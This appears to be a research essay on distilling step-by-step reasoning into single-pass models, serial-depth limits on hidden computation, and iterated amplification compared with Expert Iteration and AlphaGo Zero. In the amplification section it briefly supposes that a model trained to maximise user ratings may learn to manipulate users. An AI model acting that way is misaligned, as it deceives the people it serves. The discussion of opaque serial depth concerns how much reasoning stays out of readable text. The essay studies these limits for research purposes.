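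Deleting the written steps from the end gave much worse results than deleting them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, while the late steps depend on the early ones and must be computed in the few positions that remain.

The training takes a lot of compute and is fragile. Removing 246 tokens at eight per pass through the data takes about 31 passes over 808,000 examples. Removing 16 at a time made training on seven-digit products collapse. Even at eight per pass, one nine-digit run solved the task while another, differing only in its random seed, failed.

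### Which procedures a model could absorb

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four procedures that use more compute to answer a question, with Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The teacher answered unlabelled questions with one of the procedures. Yu and colleagues kept only the consistent answers, for example those that won a majority vote over eight attempts, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the student to give those answers directly.

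| Procedure and task | Direct answer | With the procedure | After distillation | Tokens, before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer: joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase the question, then answer: following coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Rewrite the question without bias, then answer: trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
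| List criteria, score each separately, average: judging two answers | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Chain of thought: GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The judging task measures agreement with people. The distilled judge also did well on a benchmark it had not trained on, agreeing with people 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the full procedure and 68% for GPT-4 answering directly.

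A student can beat its teacher here because the filter removes many of the teacher's random mistakes before training. Without the filter, the last-letter student reached 87.5% instead of 98%. Some of the gain does not come from deliberation. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, last-letter accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%, more than half of the total improvement.

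Distilling chain of thought on GSM8K was the one clear failure, as the student did no better than the model before distillation. Yu and colleagues say only that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. The procedures that did distil mostly tidy up the question or combine judgements that don't depend on each other. The judge writes over 2,000 tokens, but it could score its criteria in any order or all at once, whereas each line of a maths solution uses the result of the one before.

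### Dualformer's fast mode

*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 100,000 mazes solved by A*, a conventional search algorithm. A* finds the shortest path through a maze by exploring cells in order of their estimated total distance, and its trace lists every cell it considers. Each training example had a 45% chance of keeping its whole trace, a 50% chance of losing parts of it and a 5% chance of losing all of it. After training, a control token sets whether the network writes a trace before the path (slow mode) or writes only the path (fast mode).

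The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which at least one of 64 attempts was a shortest path.

| Maze size | Trained on paths only | Dualformer, fast | Dualformer, slow | Trace tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0 | 91.8 | 99.6 | 278 |
| 20 × 20 | 56.3 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 439 |
| 25 × 25 | 39.7 | 83.9 | 99.9 | 589 |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 97.6 | 854 |

Training on traces helped the network even when it wrote none, as it did for Deng and colleagues. But the gap between the fast and slow modes grew from about 8 points on the smaller mazes to about 18 on the largest. Counting the best of 64 attempts also flatters the fast mode. If three of the 64 attempts must be shortest paths, the fast mode scores 66% on the largest mazes and the slow mode 93%. The fast mode still writes the path one token at a time, so it gives no one-pass answer either. (Su and colleagues also tested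 Sokoban, but their fast-mode figures put more puzzles solved optimally than solved at all, so at least one must be wrong.)

The method helped much less with ordinary maths. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on worked solutions to competition problems and dropped steps at random. With a fifth of the steps dropped, the model solved 20.5% of the problems when it wrote its working and 13.8% when it didn't. When trained on the full solutions, it solved 19.7% and 13.1%.

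Many later methods replace the written steps with hidden ones. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes this line of work. Meta's Coconut feeds the network's internal state back in as the next input instead of a word, and trains on the final answer alone. CODI trains the hidden chain to match a whole written one. *SIM-CoT* supervises each hidden step separately, which makes training more stable. These methods produce less text, but each hidden step still takes a forward pass, so they shorten the deliberation without reducing it to a single pass.

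### Jev and the decisions it gets wrong

Some developers now sell one-pass answers as a product. TypeSafe AI's Jev takes in a situation, a question and the possible answers, and gives the probability of each answer in one forward pass of about 0.2 seconds. It makes the many small decisions inside an AI agent's loop while a language model does the writing. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested it along with 23 open configurations that work the same way. TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's weights or training data, so outsiders don't know whether it learned by imitating a model that reasons.

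Yang and colleagues measured how much thinking each of 1,131 real decision problems takes, using Qwen3.8-27B as the reference model. The model answered each problem once in a single forward pass and then ten times with a chain of thought. They defined a problem's demand as the median number of thinking tokens in the correct attempts. They excluded 300 problems on which no model clearly beat always choosing the most common label, and 93 that the reference model got right in at most half of its chain-of-thought attempts, leaving 738.

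Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the 646 problems that the reference model solves in one pass, and 74% of the other 92. Its accuracy fell from 99% on problems that need fewer than 250 thinking tokens to 50% on those that need more than 4,000. The thinking model stayed above 94% throughout, partly because the researchers had removed 93 problems that it often failed and that they think had disputed labels. Jev got 76 of those 93 wrong, and in 68 of the 76 it chose the same answer as most of the thinking model's attempts.

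The 74% is harder to interpret than the falling curve. Two of the open systems, llm2jev-27B and LitJev-27B, are the reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, with unchanged weights and a different way of reading out the answer. They solved 68.5% and 63.0% of the 92 problems, all of which the reference model had by definition failed in a single pass. Most of those problems therefore don't need written steps, and changing the prompt or the readout is enough to solve them.

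Starting from a network already trained to reason did not help a model that answers in one pass. Yang and colleagues trained an open Jev-style model called Kev from two versions of the same Qwen network, one only pre-trained and one also trained to think before answering. On the real problems, the 4-billion-parameter versions scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and the 9-billion-parameter versions both scored 90.1%. On a synthetic test, the version built on the reasoning network did worse, scoring 50% against 70% at the smaller size. Reasoning training had taught the network to use text it had already written, but a one-pass model has no such text to use.

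The synthetic test used logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev could always find what happened to one person on a given day, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. When asked which projects the person belonged to at the end, it began to fail after two changes and was right only 53% to 80% of the time after sixteen. The errors came mainly from similar records about other people rather than from the number of changes. With everyone else's entries deleted, Jev combined all sixteen changes correctly, and filling the space with unrelated essay text did not hurt its accuracy.

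Jev's confidence gives some warning of these mistakes. In the log test, Jev was less confident in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one 83% of the time. Its confidence gave almost no warning when the error came from the input. When given an out-of-date summary of the log, Jev often repeated it, and the figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance. Letting Jev hand the question to a stronger model helped little, since it did so for only 3 of its 40 errors on the real problems.

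### Serial depth

Training compressed the 2,118 tokens a model wrote when acting as a judge into four, but it did not compress 270 tokens of arithmetic at all. The length of a deliberation is a poor guide to whether a single pass can replace it. Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, is a better guide.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an exact definition of a network's depth. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding, multiplying, or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. For example, adding eight numbers has depth 3, because a circuit can add them in four pairs, then two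 pairs, then one. The network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

The limit on size rules out storing the answer to every possible input in a table. A circuit of depth about n can compute any function of n bits this way, but the table has 2ⁿ entries. Without the limit, such a table could count as a shallow way of doing any amount of reasoning.

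For a language model, the depth that matters is the longest stretch of computation between one readable token and the next, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they found an upper bound of

11,322 + 20·log₂T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. The true depth may be lower, since nobody has shown that their circuit is the shallowest. A chain of 1,000 tokens runs up to 1,000 such passes one after another, so the available depth rises to as much as 11.7 million.

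Making the network wider adds very little depth. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

layers × (4·⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width takes it to 5,160, and doubling the layers takes it to 9,840. (Redwood Research allows more powerful operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two scales don't match.) By its count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Feeding hidden states back in, as Coconut does, multiplies the opaque depth by the number of hidden steps.

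### A chain of pointers

In the list 4 8 6 7 3 1 2 5, each entry gives the position to visit next. Four hops from position 1 lead to position 8, because position 1 holds 4, position 4 holds 7, position 7 holds 2 and position 2 holds 8. A model that writes its steps does one lookup per token and writes 4, 7, 2, 8. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that k written tokens are enough for k hops, however long the list is.

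In a single pass, the network has to do the lookups in successive layers, because each lookup determines which entry to read next. If a lookup takes two layers, a 12-layer network can do at most six, even if it is made wider.

The first of two ways around this is to look up many things at once. If every position could read every other, the network could work out in one round where two hops lead from each position, which gives the list 7 5 1 2 6 4 8 3. From position 1, two hops lead to 7, and two more lead from 7 to 8, so two rounds cover four hops, and ten rounds would be enough for 1,024. But each position in a language model can read only what comes before it. When the model reads the 4 at position 1, it cannot yet read the entry at position 4. Repeating the list in the prompt would remove this obstacle, which may be one reason repeating a problem can help a model that has to answer at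 once.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, made to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a run of numbers, before the answer. Filler gives the network more positions to compute in parallel, but it adds no written intermediate results, so it can't extend a chain of dependent steps beyond what one pass through the network allows.

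The model can instead memorise the answers. There are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible lists of eight entries, and a training run could cover them all. With sixteen entries there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to cover. This growth, which also limits lookup tables, explains why a model can be trained to solve a small version of a problem completely and still fail on a slightly larger one.

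*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold of this kind on running sums, where the required depth is known. Accuracy stayed flat while too few written steps were allowed and rose once the number allowed matched the depth of the task.

Many problems probably cannot be reorganised to need fewer sequential steps. An easy Sudoku lets the solver fill in many blanks at once, but in a hard one each blank depends on a long chain of deductions about the others. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls the hard kind of problem inherently serial, and argues that simulating interacting bodies and answering mathematical questions belong to it. The argument assumes that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also applies to each problem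 in general, not to every instance. Many instances may be easy, so a model that answers in one pass can have good average accuracy and still fail on the hard ones, as Jev does.

### Too much information for one pass

Serial depth does not explain every failure. To decide whether a string of 101 zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, a circuit can add the digits in seven rounds, far fewer than a single pass through any modern model allows. Yet when Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, it fell to random guessing on this task as the strings grew longer.

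They attribute this to a limit on how much information can reach the point where the model produces its next token. In their model of a transformer, called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), the input can be split at any point into two parts. Only two things pass from the first part to the second: a summary of *a* bits, which the network prepares before it sees the second part, and up to *b* tokens of the first part, selected using the second part. A problem is hard in this sense if no fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length.

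Deciding whether most digits in a binary string are ones is hard for a network that must rely on a short summary of the first half. Suppose the string has 20 digits and the summary has 3 bits. The first half can contain anywhere from 0 to 10 ones, but the summary can take only 8 values, so at least two of the 11 possible counts must share a summary. If these are 4 and 5, and the second half has 6 ones, the totals are 10 and 11. The right answers are then no and yes, but the network receives the same summary in both cases and must get one wrong. Looking at a few individual digits doesn't help much, since the two strings can be chosen to match on those digits.

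Written steps solve the problem by letting the model carry a running count. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three problems:

- majority, as above;
- triplet matching, or whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number;
- reachability, or whether a path leads from one node of a network to another, where the steps grow with the number of links.

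The proof extends the argument about shared summaries to every token of the chain of thought. It builds two inputs that have different answers but would produce the same chain.

They then tested these problems at six sizes between 5 and 101, with 250 yes and 250 no cases at each size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped quickly to chance on all three. At its low, medium and high reasoning settings it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and matching at the largest size, but got only about 75% of the majority questions right. On problems that are easy in the BAPO sense, such as finding the largest number, models could be nearly perfect without reasoning.

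When told to reason in 50 or 100 words, GPT-5.2 closed only part of the gap on matching and reachability. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101. Without a limit it often used more than 200 words, so developers may be able to shorten chains of thought considerably before they reach the theoretical minimum.

The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow while the summary stays the same size, so it does not rule out handling 101 digits in one pass. A real network's summary might be large enough for that after the right training, and GPT-5.2 had no special training on these tasks. Similarly, Tomlinson and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised transformer needs more written steps as the numbers it multiplies get longer, but a 12-layer network in the work of Deng and colleagues learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps.

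### Missing steps or missing training

A model that fails in one pass may lack the depth or bandwidth for the task, or its training may not have taught it to use the capacity it has. More training can fix only the second problem. Multiplication is the clearest example of that problem. GPT-2 Small trained on answers alone got 29% of four-digit products right, and the same 12-layer network later got 99% of nine-digit products right. Deng and colleagues also describe another group's work in which a network of that size learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer examples. Twelve layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training had not found the right weights.

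Chain-of-thought distillation may also have failed on GSM8K partly because of the training data. Yu and colleagues' Llama-2 student was trained on 7,461 questions, and 43% of the answers it learned from were wrong. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, reached 38% without writing out any steps after training on answers to 378,000 questions. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that Llama-2 would have done the same, but its 7% doesn't show how well a model can do in one pass.

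Writing out the steps also doesn't always make up for a gap in training. Su and colleagues trained Dualformer on 20 × 20 mazes in which 30% to 50% of the cells were walls. With 10% or 20% walls, which should be easier, it solved none of 50 mazes, even with 64 attempts each in slow mode, where it writes out its reasoning. They suspect the shorter descriptions of these mazes caused the failure. When a model fails because it has too few serial steps, the slow mode succeeds where the fast mode fails, and the difference grows with the size of the problem.

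Jev's trouble with logs probably also comes partly from a lack of training. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens with sixteen changes, the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B chose the right final state in one pass 77% of the time. OpenJev-27B, an open copy of Jev fine-tuned from the same network, did so 93% of the time, so training on decisions recovered much of the lost accuracy without adding layers.

The limits on layers and training data can also apply together, so that a network needs both enough layers and enough examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch to answer questions that chain two, three or four facts together, without writing the intermediate ones. The networks learned to do this, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of facts in the chain, and the amount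 of training data grew exponentially. Teaching shorter chains before longer ones reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on decisions like Jev's. Yang and colleagues leave open whether training Jev on problems that need reasoning, or letting it take a few internal steps before answering, would raise its 50% score on the most demanding problems.

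## What the cases say about iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI on tasks that are too large for one person to do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model trained on such a task to maximise something measurable, such as user ratings, may learn to manipulate users. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building the training signal from the answers to easier questions, with a person deciding how to split up the task and combine the answers.

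The method involves a person, H, and a question-answering model, X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a question with X's help. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H uses the answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of these, H gives a final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H asks and concludes.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
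4. X trains to give the same final answers directly, without subquestions.

X starts out answering at random, so the team is initially only as good as H alone. X then learns to answer the questions H can answer alone. H can hand those questions to X and take on slightly harder ones, which X also learns. If the process works, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. The subquestions serve only to produce training data, and X may solve the task in a completely different way.

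### The same loop in Hex and Go

Anthony, Tian and Barber had already used this kind of loop for Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In their method, Expert Iteration, a slow expert (a tree search) chooses moves, and a fast apprentice (a neural network) learns to imitate the expert and then guides its next searches. They developed the method independently of AlphaGo Zero, which used about 100,000 times as much computation.

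The first expert was an MCTS with no network, which ran 10,000 simulations a move on a 9×9 board and finished each one with random moves. After training on 400,000 of its move choices, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it, so a single forward pass matched a 10,000-simulation search. When the researchers used the apprentice's probabilities to guide the search, it won 97% of games against the unguided search. Doubling the unguided simulations won only 56%. By the Elo formula, these results correspond to gains of about 600 and 42 points, so guidance from the apprentice added as much strength as about 14 doublings of unguided search, if each doubling keeps adding 42 points.

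The apprentice's strength depended on its training target. One version trained on the expert's chosen move, and another on the share of simulations each move received. Both failed to predict the expert's choice about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

In October 2017, Christiano pointed out the parallel between AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

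| | Iterated amplification | Expert Iteration | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | X | Apprentice network | Raw network |
| Amplified system | A person, or H′, with copies of X | Tree search guided by the apprentice | 1,600 simulations guided by the network |
| What the fast model learns | Final answers | Share of simulations for each move, later also game results | Share of simulations for each move, and game results |
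| What defines success | The person's way of splitting questions and combining answers | The rules of Hex | The rules of Go |
| Test before the new model takes over | None | None | Win more than 55% of 400 games |

Christiano describes this kind of training as converging towards a fixed point, a policy that amplification no longer changes. In Grill and colleagues' formula for MCTS, the search returns the network's probabilities only if every move the network might play has the same Q. At the fixed point, the network would therefore give no probability to a move that the search rates below another. A network of limited size is unlikely to achieve this in every position, and AlphaGo Zero's network was still far from it after 40 days of training.

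### A loop that works without closing the gap

The games show that the loop can make a network much stronger even if the network alone never plays as well as it does with search. Let R be the network's rating at the start of a round, G the rating that search adds, and L the part of G that training fails to pass on. The next network's rating is R + G − L, so the loop makes progress whenever L is smaller than G. Anthony and colleagues likewise say that the expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much a round can gain, and that the quality of the imitation determines how much of that lead the next apprentice gets.

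AlphaGo Zero's network went from random play to professional level this way, while its search stayed 2,130 points ahead. If the network had stopped improving by then, L would also have been about 2,130. In Hex, later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training, but the network stayed behind its current search. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, X was likewise always less accurate than the team of X and H′, because it was learning to imitate a team that kept improving.

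They conclude that collaboration only needs to help "at all". In their example, ten copies of the model that do 10% better than one copy still provide a useful training signal. This condition is too weak if training loses more than the collaboration adds. When Yu and colleagues distilled chains of thought on grade-school maths, the student kept none of the large gain from writing out the steps, so a loop based on that procedure would have made no progress.

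### Competing with systems that still search

Developers who deploy only the fast model would be at a disadvantage to rivals who search at run time. The disadvantage would be too large to accept in Go, smaller in chess and close to nothing in most Atari games. More training can shrink the gap between the fast model and the same model with search, as it does in Hex, but a rival could use the same compute to strengthen a system that also searches.

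Commenters on Christiano's post were already arguing about whether iterated amplification could produce competitive systems. Wei Dai described competitiveness with ordinary machine learning as Christiano's stated goal. Ofer thought that systems built using only distillation methods that people could trust to be safe would fall well behind. Ofer gave a developer a 5% chance of building such a system in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, a 30% chance in at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance in at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, giving "perhaps as high as 50%" for the strategy eventually training benign, state-of-the-art agents. Ofer was concerned about the restrictions on training, but a fast model would also lose some ability when search was removed.

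Developers could also accept the gap and deploy the amplified system. AlphaGo Zero does this when it plays with search, and in the general scheme in Christiano's 2017 post, the agent likewise calls its weak policy many times and acts on the result. In the 2018 paper, X instead answers alone at the end. Ord's essay for Forethought makes a related distinction between inference compute used in deployment and inference compute used inside a training programme, where iterated amplification belongs.

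Deploying the team instead of X alone takes more computation on every use. In the 2018 experiments, a team answer took 3 to 10 calls to each of X and H′, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search takes 1,600 network evaluations a move. The team also needs H, and a person can't take part in every decision of a fast system, so H′, which imitates the person's judgement, would have to take H's place. Deploying the team avoids only the last distillation, because the copies of X inside it were distilled in earlier rounds.

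### What games provide and deliberation may not

Search in Go uses exact rules, which may be the easiest part to do without, since MuZero learned its own model and still gained a lot from longer searches. But MuZero trained on the actual results of games, and iterated amplification has no equivalent of winning. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that even a game between two bad players ends with a winner, which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments.

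Iterated amplification has some grounding in the simple questions that the person answers without help. For the top-level questions, there is no outside check on whether an answer is right. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person combines the subanswers, so there is also no simple equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network before it replaced the old one.

Success in Go also has only one dimension. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people often see no distinction between a Go program's alignment and its capability. An assistant could become more capable while moving away from what its user wants. Christiano doubts that MCTS would preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, because, as Ofer explains, strongly optimising an imperfect goal gives bad results. Letting a well-meaning model think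 longer might preserve alignment. In the 2017 post, Christiano called designing such an amplification step tractable, but in *Capability amplification* (2019) he rated amplification less tractable than the programme's other research problems.

The remaining difference is that search with accurate values reliably improves play, while deliberation may not improve answers. Majority voting is a simple example. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by taking the majority of five independent attempts, and each round of training makes a single attempt as accurate as that majority was. The table shows how often a single attempt is right after each round.

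| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model usually gets right | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Question the model usually gets wrong | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

If a model usually gets half the questions right and usually gets the other half wrong, distilling its majority vote makes its answers far more consistent but leaves its average accuracy at 50%. The vote helps only if the model already usually gets most questions right. Buvanesh and colleagues measured this bias in models judging their own answers, and repeated distillation would train it into the weights. In Go, a long enough search can correct a bad first guess because it examines the positions that follow from the move.

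### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems with known answers, such as finding the shortest path between two points of a network. In one of them, the model had to follow a chain of pointers for up to 63 hops through a shuffled list of 64 elements. A hand-written program took the person's place. For this task it used the rule

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)),

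where σ^k(x) is the element k hops from x. To find where 40 hops lead, the program asks X where 20 hops lead, and then where 20 more lead from there.

X learned all five tasks while seeing correct answers only to the simplest questions, such as where one hop leads. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. The hand-written program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples. This difference would matter if people had to supply the examples, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decompositions.

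The experiments don't test what happens when the answer is too hard to produce in a single pass. The model trained on correct answers also learned every task, so a network of that size could represent the solutions. The list problem suits it particularly well, because the network's six encoder layers let every entry read every other. With one lookup per layer, it can double the number of hops six times, which is enough for 64. Christiano and colleagues also note that using a program that splits problems perfectly doesn't show whether people can split up real ones.

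### How errors pass from one round to the next

In the list problem, each question depends on two easier ones, so mistakes multiply. Questions about 2 or 3 hops are at depth 1 and need no help from X, those about 4 to 7 hops are at depth 2, and those about 32 to 63 hops are at depth 5. Suppose training adds an independent error of size ε at each depth, and every wrong subanswer spoils the final answer. X's accuracy at depth d is then

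(1 − ε)^(2^d − 1).

With an error rate of 1% per depth, X is right 73% of the time at depth 5. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is right 97% of the time. The researchers saw a milder loss of accuracy, with the team slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below.

Further training can correct such errors. X soon masters the questions that need no help, which gives the team reliable answers to use at the next depth, and so on. The hand-written programs also checked some answers and returned a question mark when the results were inconsistent. For stability, the researchers used an average of X's recent weights inside the team instead of its latest ones. None of this would correct a mistake in how H splits up questions, because X learns from H's splits at every depth.

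Repeated distillation also loses information when no amplification replaces it. *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's predictions for new examples. Early rounds remove noise that the first model picked up from its labels. But every transfer loses part of the true signal, so the error falls at first and then rises, and it is best to stop when it is lowest.

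Training without amplification has also been tested on a larger scale, in language models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained the open OLMo-2 models for several rounds on text the models had generated. Simply repeating this training improved neither text prediction nor task performance, whatever the model's size. The researchers suspect that reported successes of self-training come from people designing the training pipeline well, which brings in outside intelligence.

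### Language models trained on their own amplified answers

The closest recent relative of iterated amplification uses a team of different models. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions together, trained each one on the joint answers, and repeated this for up to three rounds, keeping the best version. Across 15 benchmarks, individual models improved by 8.0% on average, and the teams by 14.9%. A model trained this way can answer alone, without the compute needed to run the team.

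Training on a team's answers sometimes made its members worse. When the models averaged their predictions for each next token, the team scored 55.7% on the maths benchmark GSM8K, well below its members' average of 82.4%, and training on its answers lowered their score to 68.1%. Teams that debated also scored below their members, at 76.5%, but training on their answers raised the members' score to 90.7%. A team's score is therefore a poor predictor of how its members will perform after training, and a developer would need a way to check the trained models. Feng and colleagues had benchmark answers for this, which a developer working on a task beyond human judgement would lack.

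Other projects use an automatic checker where there is no win signal. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, kept only the valid plans, and trained the next generation on these and the valid plans from earlier generations. After five generations, the model solved 196% more problems in Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) and Sokoban, and 401% more in Rovers (inspired by Mars missions). Most of the gains came in the first three generations. Later generations also found longer plans, many of up to 35 steps in Blocksworld, compared with about 20 for the original model.

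Part of this increase may come from memorization, because the researchers tested each generation on the same problems that supplied its training data. A model that solves different problems by luck on each pass could collect the solutions and repeat them. The longer plans suggest that the model also learned something more general. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on valid answers is a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. They warn that any bias in the checker could accumulate over generations, and that a reward nobody has written down is hard to control.

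Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested whether such a loop teaches a model to do anything it couldn't already do with more attempts. The model, also with 4 billion parameters, used two examples of input and output to write short programs that transform text. An interpreter checked the programs, and the model trained on the correct ones for two rounds. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one attempt was correct.

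| Attempts per task | Easy tasks, before training | Easy tasks, after two rounds | Hard tasks, before training | Hard tasks, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the original with eight attempts and worse with 64, and it did worse at 64 in all four repetitions of the training. Training had made the likely solutions more likely and some of the rare ones rarer. If the original model's score rises by the same amount with each doubling of attempts, it needs about 16 attempts on easy tasks and 19 on hard ones to match the trained model's eight. Two rounds of training therefore saved about half of the attempts at that level of performance, but lowered the score the model could reach with many attempts. The gain also shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks,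 and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones.

A checker that approves only solutions the model has already found can't by itself show the model new ones. The same is true in Go, but the search there tries moves to which the network assigns low probability, and AlphaGo Zero added random noise to make sure of it. Strozzi cites an opposing result in which much longer reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. Strozzi objects that a score of zero may reflect too few samples. In the program-writing tests, types of task that scored zero on three to five examples had success rates of 5% to 38% when measured on more. Strozzi's own test covers one small model and two rounds, so it doesn't rule out that longer training would have achieved more.

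Deep Cogito, an AI company, trains much larger models with a method it calls iterated amplification. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) argues that most progress in reasoning has come from longer thinking, while the model's first guess has improved little. The company therefore trains the model on the results of its own reasoning, and for its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, it also provides a training signal for the reasoning itself. That model matched DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company spent less than $3.5 million on eight models, including the experiments. *Cogito v2 Preview* doesn't compare successive rounds or test the same model without the distillation step, so the shorter chains can't be attributed to iterated amplification alone. Deep Cogito also notes that training on the answers without the chains of thought "is not useful".
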